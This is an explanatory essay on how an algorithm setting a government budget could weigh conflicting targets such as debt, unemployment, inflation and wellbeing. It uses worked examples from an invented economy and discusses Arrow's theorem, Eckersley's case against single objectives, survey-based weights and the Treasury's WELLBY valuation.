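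Defenders of wellbeing can answer that freedoms need ranking too. A government with money for either a bus network or evening classes has to decide which opportunities matter more, and that seems to require some idea of what improves people's lives. This answer works well for spending decisions but badly for compulsory therapy. The natural response is to treat basic freedoms as constraints and rank the remaining actions by wellbeing.

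IPPR proposes a different kind of constraint, under which people alive now should have the most wellbeing and choice compatible with offering at least as much to future generations. Future generations can't be surveyed about their satisfaction, so an algorithm could apply this constraint only through things measurable today, such as the state of the climate, the schools and the public debt.

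## Combining targets that conflict

IPPR proposes maximising wellbeing today, provided this leaves future generations with at least as much. This combines two goals by making one a limit on the other. A designer could also add goals together, multiply them or rank them by importance. The formula can matter as much as the goals, because two formulas can produce opposite budgets from the same debt and unemployment figures.

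In the invented economy, debt starts at 90% of GDP and unemployment at 7%. Each extra 1% of GDP in public spending raises the debt ratio by 0.22 points and lowers unemployment by 0.3 points. The algorithm can change spending by up to 4% of GDP in either direction.

### Sums, squares and limits

The simplest combined objective is a weighted sum, which the algorithm makes as small as possible:

score = w × debt ratio + unemployment

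Extra spending of 1% of GDP adds 0.22w to the score through debt, where w is the weight on debt, and subtracts 0.3 through unemployment. Since a lower score is better, more spending improves it when w is below 0.3/0.22, or about 1.36. The algorithm then chooses the upper limit of +4% of GDP, as it did with employment alone. Above 1.36, it chooses the lower limit of −4%. A finance minister who raised w from 1.3 to 1.4, a difference nobody could defend with evidence, would move the budget by 8% of GDP.

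Squared misses, the form that Theil used, respond more gently. Suppose the government would like debt at 88% and unemployment at 4%:

loss = w × (debt ratio − 88)² + (unemployment − 4)²

Because larger misses count disproportionately more, the algorithm stops adjusting spending when the gain from moving closer to one target would only offset the loss from moving away from the other. The resulting change in spending is x = (0.9 − 0.44w) / (0.09 + 0.0484w), where w is the weight on debt. Equal weights give x = +3.3, a weight of 2 on debt gives about +0.1, and a weight of 4 gives −3.0. The budget reaches the edge of the permitted range only if w is below about 0.85 or above 5.1.

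The desired values, though, can affect the result in much the same way as weights. Suppose the government replaced 88 with 60, the reference value for debt in the EU's treaties, which ministers regard as a distant aspiration. The miss on debt would start at 30 points instead of 2, and with equal weights the algorithm would cut this year's spending by the full 4%.

A third approach is to set a limit on one target and optimise the other. If the algorithm minimises unemployment while keeping the debt ratio at or below 90.5, it spends until the ratio reaches that limit, at x = 0.5/0.22, or about 2.3.

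| Objective | Change in spending, % of GDP | Debt ratio | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, debt weight 1.3 | +4 | 90.9 | 5.8 |
| Weighted sum, debt weight 1.4 | −4 | 89.1 | 8.2 |
| Squared misses, debt weight 1 | +3.3 | 90.7 | 6.0 |
| Squared misses, debt weight 4 | −3.0 | 89.3 | 7.9 |
| Lowest unemployment, debt at most 90.5 | +2.3 | 90.5 | 6.3 |

The debt limit implies a trade-off between debt and jobs, even though it doesn't state one. Raising the limit by 0.1 points, to 90.6, would allow extra spending of 0.45% of GDP and lower unemployment by 0.136 points, or 13,600 people in a labour force of 10 million. That is 1.36 points of unemployment per point of debt, a rate economists call the shadow price of the constraint. It equals the weight at which the weighted sum switches from spending to cutting. Most optimisation software reports shadow prices automatically, and a minister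 who announces a debt limit should probably ask for them.

The shadow price drops to zero if the limit is 91%, since even the largest permitted increase in spending leaves debt at 90.9%. If the limit is 89%, no permitted budget meets it, so the algorithm cannot choose one. The algorithm also gets no credit for doing better than the limit requires, so it tends to stop exactly at the limit, where any bad luck causes a breach. For example, if the multiplier turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0.6, the budget in the last row would lead to debt of 90.8%.

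A strict priority order is more extreme, because it uses the second target only to break ties between the options that are best on the first. With debt first, the algorithm makes the same 4% cut as it did with debt alone, because no other budget ties for the lowest debt. Priority orders make sense mainly when an option either meets the first target or doesn't, such as respecting a basic right, and the first target then works like a constraint.

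### The Pareto frontier

An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no target can improve without another getting worse. With a multiplier of 0.6, every permitted budget in the invented economy is on the frontier, because less debt always comes with more unemployment. With a multiplier of 0.9, extra spending lowers both debt and unemployment in the first year, so the frontier for these two targets is a single budget, +4, and any sensible way of combining them would choose it.

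Rosenfeld and Xu distinguish efficiency, meaning reaching the frontier, from equity, meaning the choice of a point on it. An algorithm can help a great deal with efficiency. If one budget has lower debt and lower unemployment than another, the algorithm can discard the worse one without any weights on the two targets.

A weighted sum cannot always reach every point on the frontier. Suppose the government must choose between three indivisible packages. Package P leads to debt of 89% and unemployment of 8%, Q to 91% and 6%, and R to 90% and 7.2%. None is worse than another on both targets, so all three are on the frontier. If the weight on unemployment is 1, R has a better weighted sum than P only when the weight on debt is below 0.8, and a better one than Q only when it is above 1.2. No weight meets both conditions, so the algorithm would never recommend R, even if the government wanted a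 compromise.

On a graph of debt against unemployment, R lies in a dent in the frontier, slightly above the straight line from P to Q. Minimising a weighted sum means moving a straight line until it touches the frontier, and a straight line can't touch the inside of a dent, so no weights select R. The other two forms can select it. Minimising squared misses from 88 and 4 does so for any debt weight between about 1.25 and 1.92, and so does minimising unemployment with a debt limit of 90. Dents are likely wherever a policy can't be divided into small steps, such as a hospital that a region either builds or doesn't.

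### Units and zero points

A weight has no meaning without units. With w = 1 in the weighted sum, the algorithm raises spending by 4%. If a programmer stored unemployment as 0.07 instead of 7 but left debt as 90, the same weight would make debt count a hundred times as much. The algorithm would then cut spending by 4%, even though the code would look the same.

The usual remedy is to rescale each target, often so that the worst option scores 1 and the best scores 0. In the invented economy, debt ranges over 1.76 points and unemployment over 2.4. With equal weights on the rescaled figures, every budget gets the same score, because a step that worsens one target by an eighth of its range improves the other by an eighth of its range. A designer could instead divide by the spread between countries. Debt ratios in the EU span 118 points. If unemployment rates spanned 8, equal weights would make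 a point of debt count only about a fifteenth as much as a point of unemployment. Rescaling therefore replaces one hidden weight with another, so anyone who says the targets are weighted equally should also say how they scaled them.

Multiplying targets avoids the problem of units, since changing a target's units multiplies every option's score by the same number. The AI Economist, software that learns tax schedules in a simulated economy, multiplies equality by productivity. But each factor needs a zero point, and the choice of zero point can change which option is best. If the score is (92 − debt ratio) × (10 − unemployment), the best budget is a small cut, x = −0.5. If the 92 becomes 95, the best budget is x = +4. The formula also fails when both factors are negative. With debt at 93 and unemployment at 11, both factors are −1 and the score is +1, which is higher than the 0.5 for debt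 of 91.5 and unemployment of 9.

### Adding up people

The same formulas can combine people's outcomes instead of national targets. The table gives the life satisfaction of three people under three policies.

| Policy | Satisfaction, 0–10 | Sum | Product | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8 | 18 | 128 | 2 |
| B | 4, 6, 7 | 17 | 168 | 4 |
| C | 2.1, 5, 5 | 12.1 | 52.5 | 2.1 |

The utilitarian rule adds up wellbeing and selects A. The maximin rule counts only the worst-off person's wellbeing and selects B, as does the product. Maximin is a simplified version of a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to basic goods such as income and rights. Maximin's weakness is that, if B is unavailable, it ranks C above A, even though C leaves two people three points worse off each and a third person only a tenth of a point better off.

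A prioritarian rule lies between the two. It transforms each person's wellbeing so that gains count for more when a person has less, then adds up the results. If the transformation is a square root, A scores 7.07, B 7.10 and C 5.92, so B narrowly beats A. Most people would probably find this ranking reasonable, but it depends on the curve, and A would win with a gentler one.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

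A designer who wants to avoid weights might rank the options by each target separately and combine the rankings by majority vote, as in an election. This can fail to produce a best option even when there are only three, such as buying back bonds, hiring workers and opening clinics. Suppose the order by debt is bonds, hiring, clinics, and the order by employment is hiring, clinics, bonds. If the new jobs are bad enough, the order by wellbeing might be clinics, bonds, hiring. Two of the three rankings then put bonds above hiring, two put hiring above clinics, and two put clinics above bonds, so every option loses to another.

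The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He was concerned with people's preferences, and asked for a rule that meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
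- The combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five. The strict priority order meets the first four, but it makes the top target what Arrow called a dictator. Rescaling by the best and worst options breaks the fourth. If a terrible package with debt of 95% and unemployment of 6.5% is added to packages P and Q, Q wins because the debt scale is stretched. If the added package instead has debt of 90% and unemployment of 12%, P wins. Whoever draws up the list could therefore decide the result by adding an option that nobody would choose.

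According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the theorem applies to targets as well as people, but only where its conditions make sense. The first condition is often too demanding. If the options lie on a line and each ranking has one favourite, with options getting worse the further they are from it, majority voting produces no circles and the middle favourite wins. Budgets in the invented economy lie on such a line. The favourites are −4 for debt, +4 for employment and +2.5 for the wellbeing score, so majority voting among the three targets would choose +2.5. This compromise is less fair than it looks, because wellbeing decides the result only by having the middle favourite, and the result would be the same if debt were ten times as dangerous.

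Rankings also leave out most of the information. Ranking budgets by debt shows which leads to less debt, but not whether the gap is 0.1 points or 10. Measuring the gaps isn't enough to avoid the problem, though. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if each person's wellbeing has a proper scale but nobody can compare one person's scale with another's. Debt and unemployment likewise have exact units, but data can't show how many points of one are worth a point of the other. A weight supplies this comparison, so Arrow's theorem rules out a dependable answer from rankings alone, but not the weighted sum or the squared misses.

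Comparisons between people have to come from the measure of wellbeing. For maximin, the measure must show who is worse off, and for the utilitarian sum, whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. The prioritarian rule also requires a true zero, and it is doubtful that "not at all satisfied" on a survey is one. Such comparisons are easier to defend for things like income, health or what people are able to do than for private feelings. An algorithm that averages life satisfaction avoids Arrow's theorem only to the extent that one person's 7 means the same level of satisfaction as another's.

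Another theorem supports using sums. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals choose consistently between risky prospects, and a planner respects their unanimous preferences, the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The philosopher Thornley points out that the theorem also requires the planner's own preferences to be consistent in the same way. Harsanyi's result supports adding up how well people's lives go, but not adding a debt ratio to an unemployment rate, because the tenth percentage point of unemployment may harm people far more than the first.

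### Eckersley's case against a single objective

Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, accepted that Arrow's conditions may not apply to an AI system. He relied instead on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. These theorems show that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all of a short list of principles that each seem hard to give up. Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense.

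A government could face this problem with migration. Suppose 10 million people have an average life satisfaction of 7. A million refugees arrive, their satisfaction rises from 4 to 6, and nobody else's changes. The national average falls to 6.9, so an algorithm that maximises it would have kept the refugees out, although admitting them helped a million people and harmed nobody. Maximising the total avoids this mistake. But the total can also be higher in an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living than in a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and every known formula has some similarly troubling result.

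Eckersley proposed uncertain objectives instead. One version is a partial ordering, in which the algorithm ranks two options only when there is enough agreement on which is better. Suppose reasonable people put the weight on debt in the weighted sum between 0.8 and 1.2. Extra spending scores higher than cuts at every weight in that range, so the algorithm can recommend it. If the range is 1 to 2, spending scores higher at some weights and cuts score higher at others, so the algorithm leaves the budgets unranked.

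The other version assigns probabilities to complete objectives. If the right weight has a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 2, extra spending is probably the better policy. Designers should report those probabilities rather than average the weights. The average is 1.4, which is just above the threshold, so the algorithm would recommend the largest cut even though that cut has a 60% chance of being wrong.

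One practical reply to Eckersley is that next year's budget hardly affects who will exist, so a finance ministry can often use a formula that would break down in population ethics. A designer could also choose which principle to give up. Thornley describes population ethics as a field where every answer has some unattractive implication and philosophers choose different ones. The theorems apply to ministers as well as algorithms, so handing the decision to a person doesn't make the principles compatible.

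Partial orderings may not avoid the problem either. Thornley, discussing some other proofs, noted that Gustaf Arrhenius's later theorems hold even when the ranking may have gaps and need not be fully consistent. A government that cannot rank two budgets also still makes a decision, since leaving spending unchanged is itself one of the budgets. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Eckersley among many critics of the wider assumption that a utility function can represent human preferences well enough for an AI system to optimise. For public budgets, Eckersley's strongest point is probably that an algorithm should show when its recommendation depends on a weight people disagree about.

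### A set of options instead of a score

Reinforcement learning usually requires a single reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each target (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). After each simulated year, the software might receive one number for debt, one for employment and one for wellbeing. A utility function, which represents what the user wants, then turns these numbers into a score. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) argues that this separation is useful even for problems with one reward. Designers who are unsure of the objective can have the software learn several policies and choose between them later.

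If the utility function is curved, its designers must also decide whether to apply it before or after combining the years. Suppose the target is 4% unemployment. One policy leads to 4% this year and 8% next year, and another leads to 6% in both. Squaring the average miss gives both policies a penalty of 4. Squaring each year's miss and adding the results gives the first a penalty of 16 and the second a penalty of 8. The right method depends on whether a good year can make up for a bad one, which it can't for somebody who loses their home in the bad year.

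Basheer, Nechifor and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing national economic policy outcomes for sustainable development*, applied a similar idea to a whole economy. They built a model of Egypt with ten household groups and fifteen kinds of production, and gave a search algorithm seven objectives: higher GDP, higher urban and rural incomes, lower inequality nationally and within urban and rural areas, and lower carbon dioxide emissions.

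The search imitated evolution by simulating packages of taxes, subsidies and cash transfers from 2021 to 2035, keeping the best, mixing their settings, adding random changes and repeating the process. After 1.8 million simulations, the researchers discarded every package that another one beat, which left 19,723.

Packages at different ends of this frontier used the same instruments in opposite ways. The package for high GDP halved government transfers to households, while the one for low inequality raised them by 440% and sent most of the money to poor urban households. The package for low emissions cut petroleum subsidies by about 90% and raised transfers by 286% to soften the rise in prices. Basheer and colleagues also identified a compromise that lowered emissions and inequality and kept growth close to its existing path. This compromise was not an average of the other packages, because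 policy effects in the model are not simply additive.

The conflicts became milder as the researchers added instruments. With transfers alone, lower inequality came with slower growth, because money for households left less for investment. Adding income taxes reduced inequality further and improved growth, and the conflicts were smallest when the search could also change producer and sales taxes. This is consistent with Tinbergen's rule that a government needs at least as many instruments as targets. A government may want to check whether another instrument would reduce the conflict before it argues about weights.

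The Manchester tool's seven objectives included neither unemployment nor public debt, so the search could discard a package that created more jobs or left less debt than the one that beat it. The researchers intended officials and citizens to negotiate over the results, but they had not tried this in Egypt and chose the compromise themselves to stand in for a negotiated one. *Analyzing the Application of the Sustainable Development Goals for Egypt* (Badr, El Seidy and colleagues, 2022), published the same year, used an older approach, goal programming, which, like Theil's method, looks for the one allocation closest to a set of desired values. A single allocation is much easier to act on than 19,723 packages, but it doesn't show what the country would gain by giving up a little of one goal.

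### Thirty-one indicators and no ranking

In *Counting What Counts* (May 2026), the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators for judging a country's progress alongside GDP. The indicators range from conflict deaths and greenhouse gas emissions to loneliness and the wealth of the richest 1%. They include life satisfaction and a measure of labour underuse that is broader than the unemployment rate, but not public debt.

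The Group acknowledges that a dashboard cannot show whether the country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. With 31 indicators, such conflicts will occur almost every time. If each indicator were equally likely to favour either of two policies, independently of the others, the chance that one policy would win on all 31 would be about one in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, so the true chance is higher, but a rule that discards only policies that are worse on every indicator would still discard very few.

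The members discussed a headline number at length but could not agree on one, and they offered two illustrations. One adjusts household income per head up or down according to how inequality compares with a fixed reference level. The other also lowers the figure when health, the environment or another dimension falls short of a benchmark, such as the median. The second may describe a country well, but if an algorithm optimised it, improving health beyond the benchmark would not raise the algorithm's score.

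Governments have not agreed on whether to use a single headline number. The United Nations (2026) reported in September, after more than 160 submissions, that some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single index. Talks resumed in November and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. Bizikova and Adhikari found the same split in reactions to the dashboard. Some writers believe only a single number can compete with GDP, because GDP's influence comes from its simplicity, while others think no single number should represent poverty, inequality and everything else.

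### The person who chooses applies weights too

One objection to frontiers and dashboards is that they only postpone the weighting. Someone eventually picks an option, and the choice implies that some targets matter more than others. In the invented economy, a minister who leaves spending unchanged behaves like an algorithm that penalises squared misses from targets of 88 and 4, with a weight of 2.05 on debt. On this view, it would be more honest to write the weight down.

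The objection is right that any choice trades one target against another, but the weight a choice implies depends on the formula the critic assumes. With a desired debt ratio of 60 instead of 88, the same decision implies a weight of 0.14. A minister who picked package R would not be using a weighted sum. People may also be better at judging outcomes than at setting abstract weights. Hardly anyone could say whether debt should have a weight of 1.3 or 1.4, but most people would have a view on whether to accept 120,000 more unemployed people to lower the debt ratio by 0.9 points.

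Choosing case by case leads to inconsistent decisions. Suppose one ministry accepts a measure that lowers the debt ratio by 0.1 points and raises unemployment by 0.2, while another rejects one that would lower debt by the same amount and raise unemployment by only 0.1. Reversing both decisions would leave debt where it was and put 10,000 people back in work. The ministries would have avoided this mistake if they had both given unemployment the same weight relative to debt.

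A set of options also gives power to whoever shortens the list. No cabinet will read 19,723 packages, and an official who presents five has already ruled out the rest. The official should at least explain how they chose the five and let ministers ask for packages that fall between them.

For a national budget, which a government sets once a year, a shortlist with shadow prices seems better than a single score. A benefits agency that decides thousands of cases a day can't give a minister a shortlist for each one, so it needs a score, and somebody has to set the weights in advance.

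## Choosing how much each target counts

In the invented economy's wellbeing score, one point of unemployment counts as much as 1.66 points of inflation, and the algorithm raises spending by 2.5% of GDP. It would raise spending by 1.5% if the ratio were 1, and by the maximum of 4% if the ratio were 5. Designers can take this ratio from economic theory, surveys of how satisfied people are, or past government choices. The resulting ratios differ a good deal, sometimes even between two studies of the same kind.

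### Weights from economic theory

Economists long chose the weights in a central bank's loss function more or less by assumption. Woodford (2001), in *The Taylor Rule and Optimal Monetary Policy*, explains how to derive them from the welfare of a typical household. The household cares about its consumption and how much it works. In his model, inflation harms it indirectly, because firms change their prices at different times.

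Suppose prices are rising by 4% a year and half the firms have not yet raised theirs. Products that cost the same to make now sell at prices 4% apart, and shoppers switch to the cheaper ones. If each 1% difference in price shifts relative sales by about 8%, firms with old prices sell almost a third more than the others. The economy then makes too much of the cheaper products and too little of the rest. Doubling inflation doubles the price gaps and roughly quadruples the waste, so the loss function uses the square of inflation.

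The other source of harm is the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if all prices adjusted freely. When output is too low, people would gladly work a little more for what they could buy with the pay. This loss also grows with the square of the miss. Together they give

loss = inflation² + λ × (output gap − x*)², with λ = κ / θ

Here x* is the best output gap, slightly above zero because firms with market power produce too little. θ is how strongly sales respond to price differences, and κ is how much inflation rises when the output gap widens by a point. The weight λ is small if shoppers switch readily, because misaligned prices then waste a lot, and if prices adjust slowly, because they then stay misaligned for longer. Woodford's θ is 7.88 and his κ about 0.024, which makes λ about 0.003. That is for quarterly inflation. Annual rates are four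 times as large, and squaring turns the four into 16, so the weight becomes 0.048. (Economists sometimes quote 0.1 as Woodford's weight, but that number belongs to a different formula, a price index with a small allowance for the output gap.)

The typical household is also the weak point of the derivation. In this model, a recession makes everyone work slightly less, and nobody loses a job or falls behind on the rent while their neighbours carry on as before. The model therefore understates the harm recessions do.

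*Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* (Debortoli, Kim and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise in a larger model estimated on American data, where both wages and prices are slow to adjust. The exact welfare formula for that model has more than 90 target variables, far too many to explain to the public, so the paper looked for the formula using only inflation and the output gap that would bring household welfare closest to its level under the best possible policy. The best weight on the output gap was 1.042, more than twenty times Woodford's.

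These weights apply to output, so a designer has to convert them for an unemployment target. Unemployment typically moves about half as much as output, so its squared deviation from target is about a quarter as large and needs about four times the weight. The last column of the table shows the result of using each weight in the invented economy to minimise (inflation − 2)² + weight × (unemployment − 4)².

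| Weight on output gap | Equivalent weight on unemployment | Welfare cost, % of consumption | Change in spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 (Woodford) | 0.19 | 0.47 | +1.9 |
| 0.25 (the Fed's dual mandate) | 1 | 0.14 | +3.1 |
| 1.042 (best simple formula) | 4.2 | 0.04 | +4 (limit) |

The middle row gives inflation and unemployment equal weight, as Janet Yellen, then a senior Fed official, did in 2012 when she described the bank's two goals.

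Part of the increase from 0.048 to 1.042 comes from how shoppers respond to prices. In the estimated model, a 1% price difference shifts sales by only 2.6%, and using that figure in Woodford's formula raises the weight to 0.30. The weight is also higher because prices and wages in the model rise automatically in line with past inflation, which makes inflation less disruptive. Without these automatic rises, the best weight falls to about 0.32, and Debortoli and colleagues concede that data on individual prices give little support for including them.

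The remaining reason is that the simple formula has no term for wages, even though wage swings harm households in this model. Stabilising the output gap also steadies wages, so the output gap gets extra weight to account for some of that harm. A designer who copied the 1.042 weight into an objective that already penalised wage swings would count some of the harm twice. Adding or removing a target therefore means working out the other weights again.

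The exact weight matters less than one might expect from the size of this disagreement. In the larger model, any weight between about 0.5 and 1.5 did nearly as well as the best one, and allowing for large errors in measuring the output gap lowered the best weight only to 0.96. The choice between Woodford's model and the larger one matters much more. That choice depends on how firms set prices and how shoppers respond, which economists can at least investigate.

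### Weights from life satisfaction surveys

Surveys avoid relying on a typical household by asking actual people how their lives are going. *Preferences over Inflation and Unemployment* (Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald, 2000) uses answers from 264,710 people in twelve European countries between 1975 and 1991. Interviewers asked whether respondents were very, fairly, not very or not at all satisfied with their lives, but did not ask what they thought of inflation or unemployment. The economists scored the answers from 4 (very satisfied) down to 1 (not at all satisfied).

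They first removed the part of each answer that age, income, marriage, having a job and other personal characteristics could explain. Then they averaged what was left for each country and year, and compared the resulting 150 averages with unemployment and inflation. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries, for years that were good or bad everywhere, and for each country's own trend.

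A one-point rise in unemployment went with a fall of 0.02 in average satisfaction, even with people's own employment held constant. The economists read this as fear of unemployment. People who actually lose their jobs suffer much more, about 0.33 each, and a one-point rise puts roughly one person in a hundred in that position. An extra point of inflation went with a fall of 0.014. The ratio is therefore

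(0.02 + 0.33 × 0.01) / 0.014 = 0.0233 / 0.014 ≈ 1.66

The figure of 0.33 comes from comparing people in the same income group, yet it slightly exceeds the gap in satisfaction between the poorest and richest quarters of the population. This supports the view that benefits cannot fully replace a job.

Most of the 1.66, however, comes from the 0.02 effect on everybody else, which makes up 86% of the estimated harm from unemployment. That estimate is based on only 150 country averages and depends on the method. Without the separate national trends, the effects are 0.028 for unemployment and 0.012 for inflation, and the same calculation gives a ratio of 2.6. The invented government would then raise spending by 3.9% of GDP instead of 2.5%.

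Blanchflower, Bell and colleagues (2014), in *The happiness tradeoff between unemployment and inflation*, extended the data to more than a million people in 31 countries, up to the early 2010s. They calculate the ratio as (0.0168 + 0.004) / 0.0037, or 5.6. The numerator, which measures the effect of unemployment, is close to the earlier figure of 0.0233. Nearly all the difference between the two ratios comes from inflation, which appears to hurt people only about a quarter as much as in the older data.

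People in different places may weigh unemployment and inflation differently. For a group of core eurozone countries that includes Germany, France and the Netherlands, Blanchflower and colleagues put the ratio of unemployment's weight to inflation's at about 0.7, so inflation counted more. Their figures for smaller groups need some caution, since the paper gives two ratios for Eastern Europe, 21.9 and 2.0.

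In the invented economy, the algorithm minimises ratio × unemployment + inflation, so the best spending increase is 1.5 times the ratio, up to the limit.

| One point of unemployment counts as | Change in spending, % of GDP | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points of inflation (core eurozone) | +1.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 1 point (equal weights) | +1.5 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.66 points (Di Tella and colleagues) | +2.5 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
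| 5 points (just below Blanchflower and colleagues) | +4 (limit) | 5.8 | 3.6 |

Any ratio above 2.67 leads to the limit, so this government does not have to choose between 4 and 6. It still needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 2.67, and the studies disagree about that.

It also needs an estimate of how long the effects last, because the ratio compares one year of unemployment with one year of inflation. If the extra inflation lasted three years and the extra jobs only one, a ratio of 5 would act like 1.67, and the best increase would be back at 2.5%. *Is Business Cycle Volatility Costly* (Wolfers, 2003) makes a similar calculation for lowering inflation. Reducing inflation permanently by one point might raise unemployment by two points for a year. At Wolfers's ratio of roughly 5, that is as bad as ten extra points of inflation for a year, while the permanent gain, discounted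 at 6%, is equivalent to avoiding about 16. He called the decision a close call because it would reverse if some of the unemployment lingered or inflation rose again.

### What the inflation of 2021–23 adds

Much of the data behind the higher ratios comes from years of low inflation. The price rises of 2021–23 offered a chance to test those ratios, but several of the newer studies rely on earlier surveys. *How does monetary policy affect welfare* (El-Jahel, MacCulloch and Shafiee, 2021) estimated a loss function from people's answers about how close they felt to their best possible life and how they felt emotionally. The survey data ran from 2005 to 2019, according to The Spinoff. *The Societal Costs of Inflation and Unemployment* (2023) covers 1.9 million people in 156 countries, but only up to 2021.

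Newsroom's *How to shake off the inflation blues* reports that, in MacCulloch's research, poor mental wellbeing correlated 12 times as strongly with unemployment as with inflation. To set weights, a designer needs to know how much a one-point change in each rate affects wellbeing. The strength of a correlation depends partly on how much each rate happened to vary, so this finding alone does not justify weighting unemployment 12 times as heavily.

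By contrast, *The well-being cost of inflation inequalities* (2023) found that in France, when the price of a good rises, the people who buy it lose satisfaction relative to everyone else, so aggregate figures understate how much the inflation crisis reduced wellbeing. If the same is true elsewhere, ratios based on national averages are too high, and the best ratio might well be below 2.67 after all. An algorithm with only one national inflation rate in its objective would also fail to distinguish higher flight prices from higher heating prices.

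### How far to trust the survey ratios

An algorithm needs an estimate of how satisfaction would change if the government changed unemployment, and a correlation is not enough to provide one. A banking crisis can destroy jobs and savings together, and a comparison of survey averages would then attribute some of the harm from lost savings to unemployment. Di Tella and colleagues described their main aim as documenting correlations. The individual figure of 0.33 has a related problem, because unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs or take longer to find new ones. Factory closures give better evidence because they put people out of work whether or not they were already unhappy.

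Because feelings adapt, a survey may give long-term unemployment too little weight. According to research cited by Blanchflower and colleagues, people who were once unemployed are also less satisfied even after they return to work, and people who lived through high inflation remain less happy later. A ratio based on this year's rates leaves out these lasting effects.

The most basic objection is that averaging the answers assumes the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose everyone answers 7 under one policy, while under another half answer 5 and half answer 8. The averages are 7 and 6.5, so the first policy looks better. But if the step from 7 to 8 is really three times as large as each step below it, the second policy has the higher average wellbeing. We can't tell from the answers alone which spacing is right. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang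 showed that stretching the scale in this way could overturn several well-known results of happiness research.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that many of those reversals would require people to use the scale in an implausibly uneven way. Some reversals are impossible if people who give the same answer feel about equally well. For example, if higher unemployment lowers the share of people above every point on the scale, average wellbeing falls however the steps are spaced. Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, one of the economists behind the 1.66, later found that the worse people rate their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they are to leave. The relationship is close to a straight line, which would be unlikely if the steps were very unequal.

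These replies are a good defence of the claim that unemployment is bad for people, but a weaker defence of any particular weight, because the ratio can change a lot without either effect changing sign. Wolfers scored the same half a million European answers in four ways. The ratio was 3.7 when he numbered the categories 1 to 4, 7.0 when he counted only the share of people who were "very satisfied", and 4.6 or 4.7 when he assumed that satisfaction follows a bell curve. The uncertainty around a figure was often wider than the differences between the figures. The range for the 3.7 estimate was 2.1 to 8.1, which in the invented economy means anything from a 3.2% increase in spending to the limit. A designer using a survey ratio should run the algorithm with several scorings and report any change in the recommendation.

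### Putting a price on wellbeing

A ministry that must choose between a clinic and a cheaper road needs to compare wellbeing with money, which a ratio between unemployment and inflation does not let it do. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) makes this comparison with the WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. British officials value it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a programme raises participants' satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000, or £2,600 per person per year.

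The guidance is still in use. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update it. She pointed to the 2021 document and to a February revision of the Green Book, the government's main manual for judging spending proposals, and announced no new value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines a proposal's social value as all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing, not only financial returns.

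The WELLBY can be used to put a monetary value on the survey results. Converted from a four-category scale to a 0 to 10 scale, the loss of 0.33 becomes about 1.1 points. A year of unemployment therefore means a loss of wellbeing worth about £14,300 to the person, on top of the lost income. A hiring scheme with a net cost of £10,000 per job would be worthwhile for the wellbeing gain alone.

If the ministry also counted everyone else's fear, it would add roughly £139,000 per job lost. This assumes the invented country has 16 million adults. One point of unemployment is 100,000 people, so there are 160 adults for every job lost, and each of them loses about 0.067 points. The case for an expensive hiring scheme would then rest almost entirely on the 150 country averages. Under the Treasury's guidance, officials should have most confidence in randomised trials and natural experiments, and only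 limited confidence in most other comparisons. A cautious ministry would therefore use the £14,300 and mention the additional £139,000 as a possibility.

The price itself is also open to dispute. The guidance reworks a study for the water company Anglian Water on how flooding affects customers' life satisfaction. Using the WELLBY put the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 per property, while asking customers to value a lower risk of it gave £101,500. For flooding outside the home, the figures were about £16,400 and £7,200. Neither method is obviously right. Customers asked to value the risk may not foresee how bad a flood will be, and the life satisfaction figures may reflect other problems in the areas that flooded.

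The price matters when the government decides how large the budget should be. It does not affect the choice between two programmes with the same budget, because it multiplies the benefits of both by the same number.

### Why debt gets no weight from surveys

Surveys give no comparable weight for public debt. Most people do not know their country's debt ratio, and few would feel any different if it rose from 90% to 91%. The Treasury's guidance notes that debt can be stressful, but it is referring to personal debt. An economist could add the debt ratio to the regressions, but the result would be hard to interpret. Debt usually jumps in recessions and banking crises, so the regressions would attribute some of the harm they cause to debt, while the benefits of whatever the government bought would raise satisfaction. Much of the cost of debt also comes after the survey.

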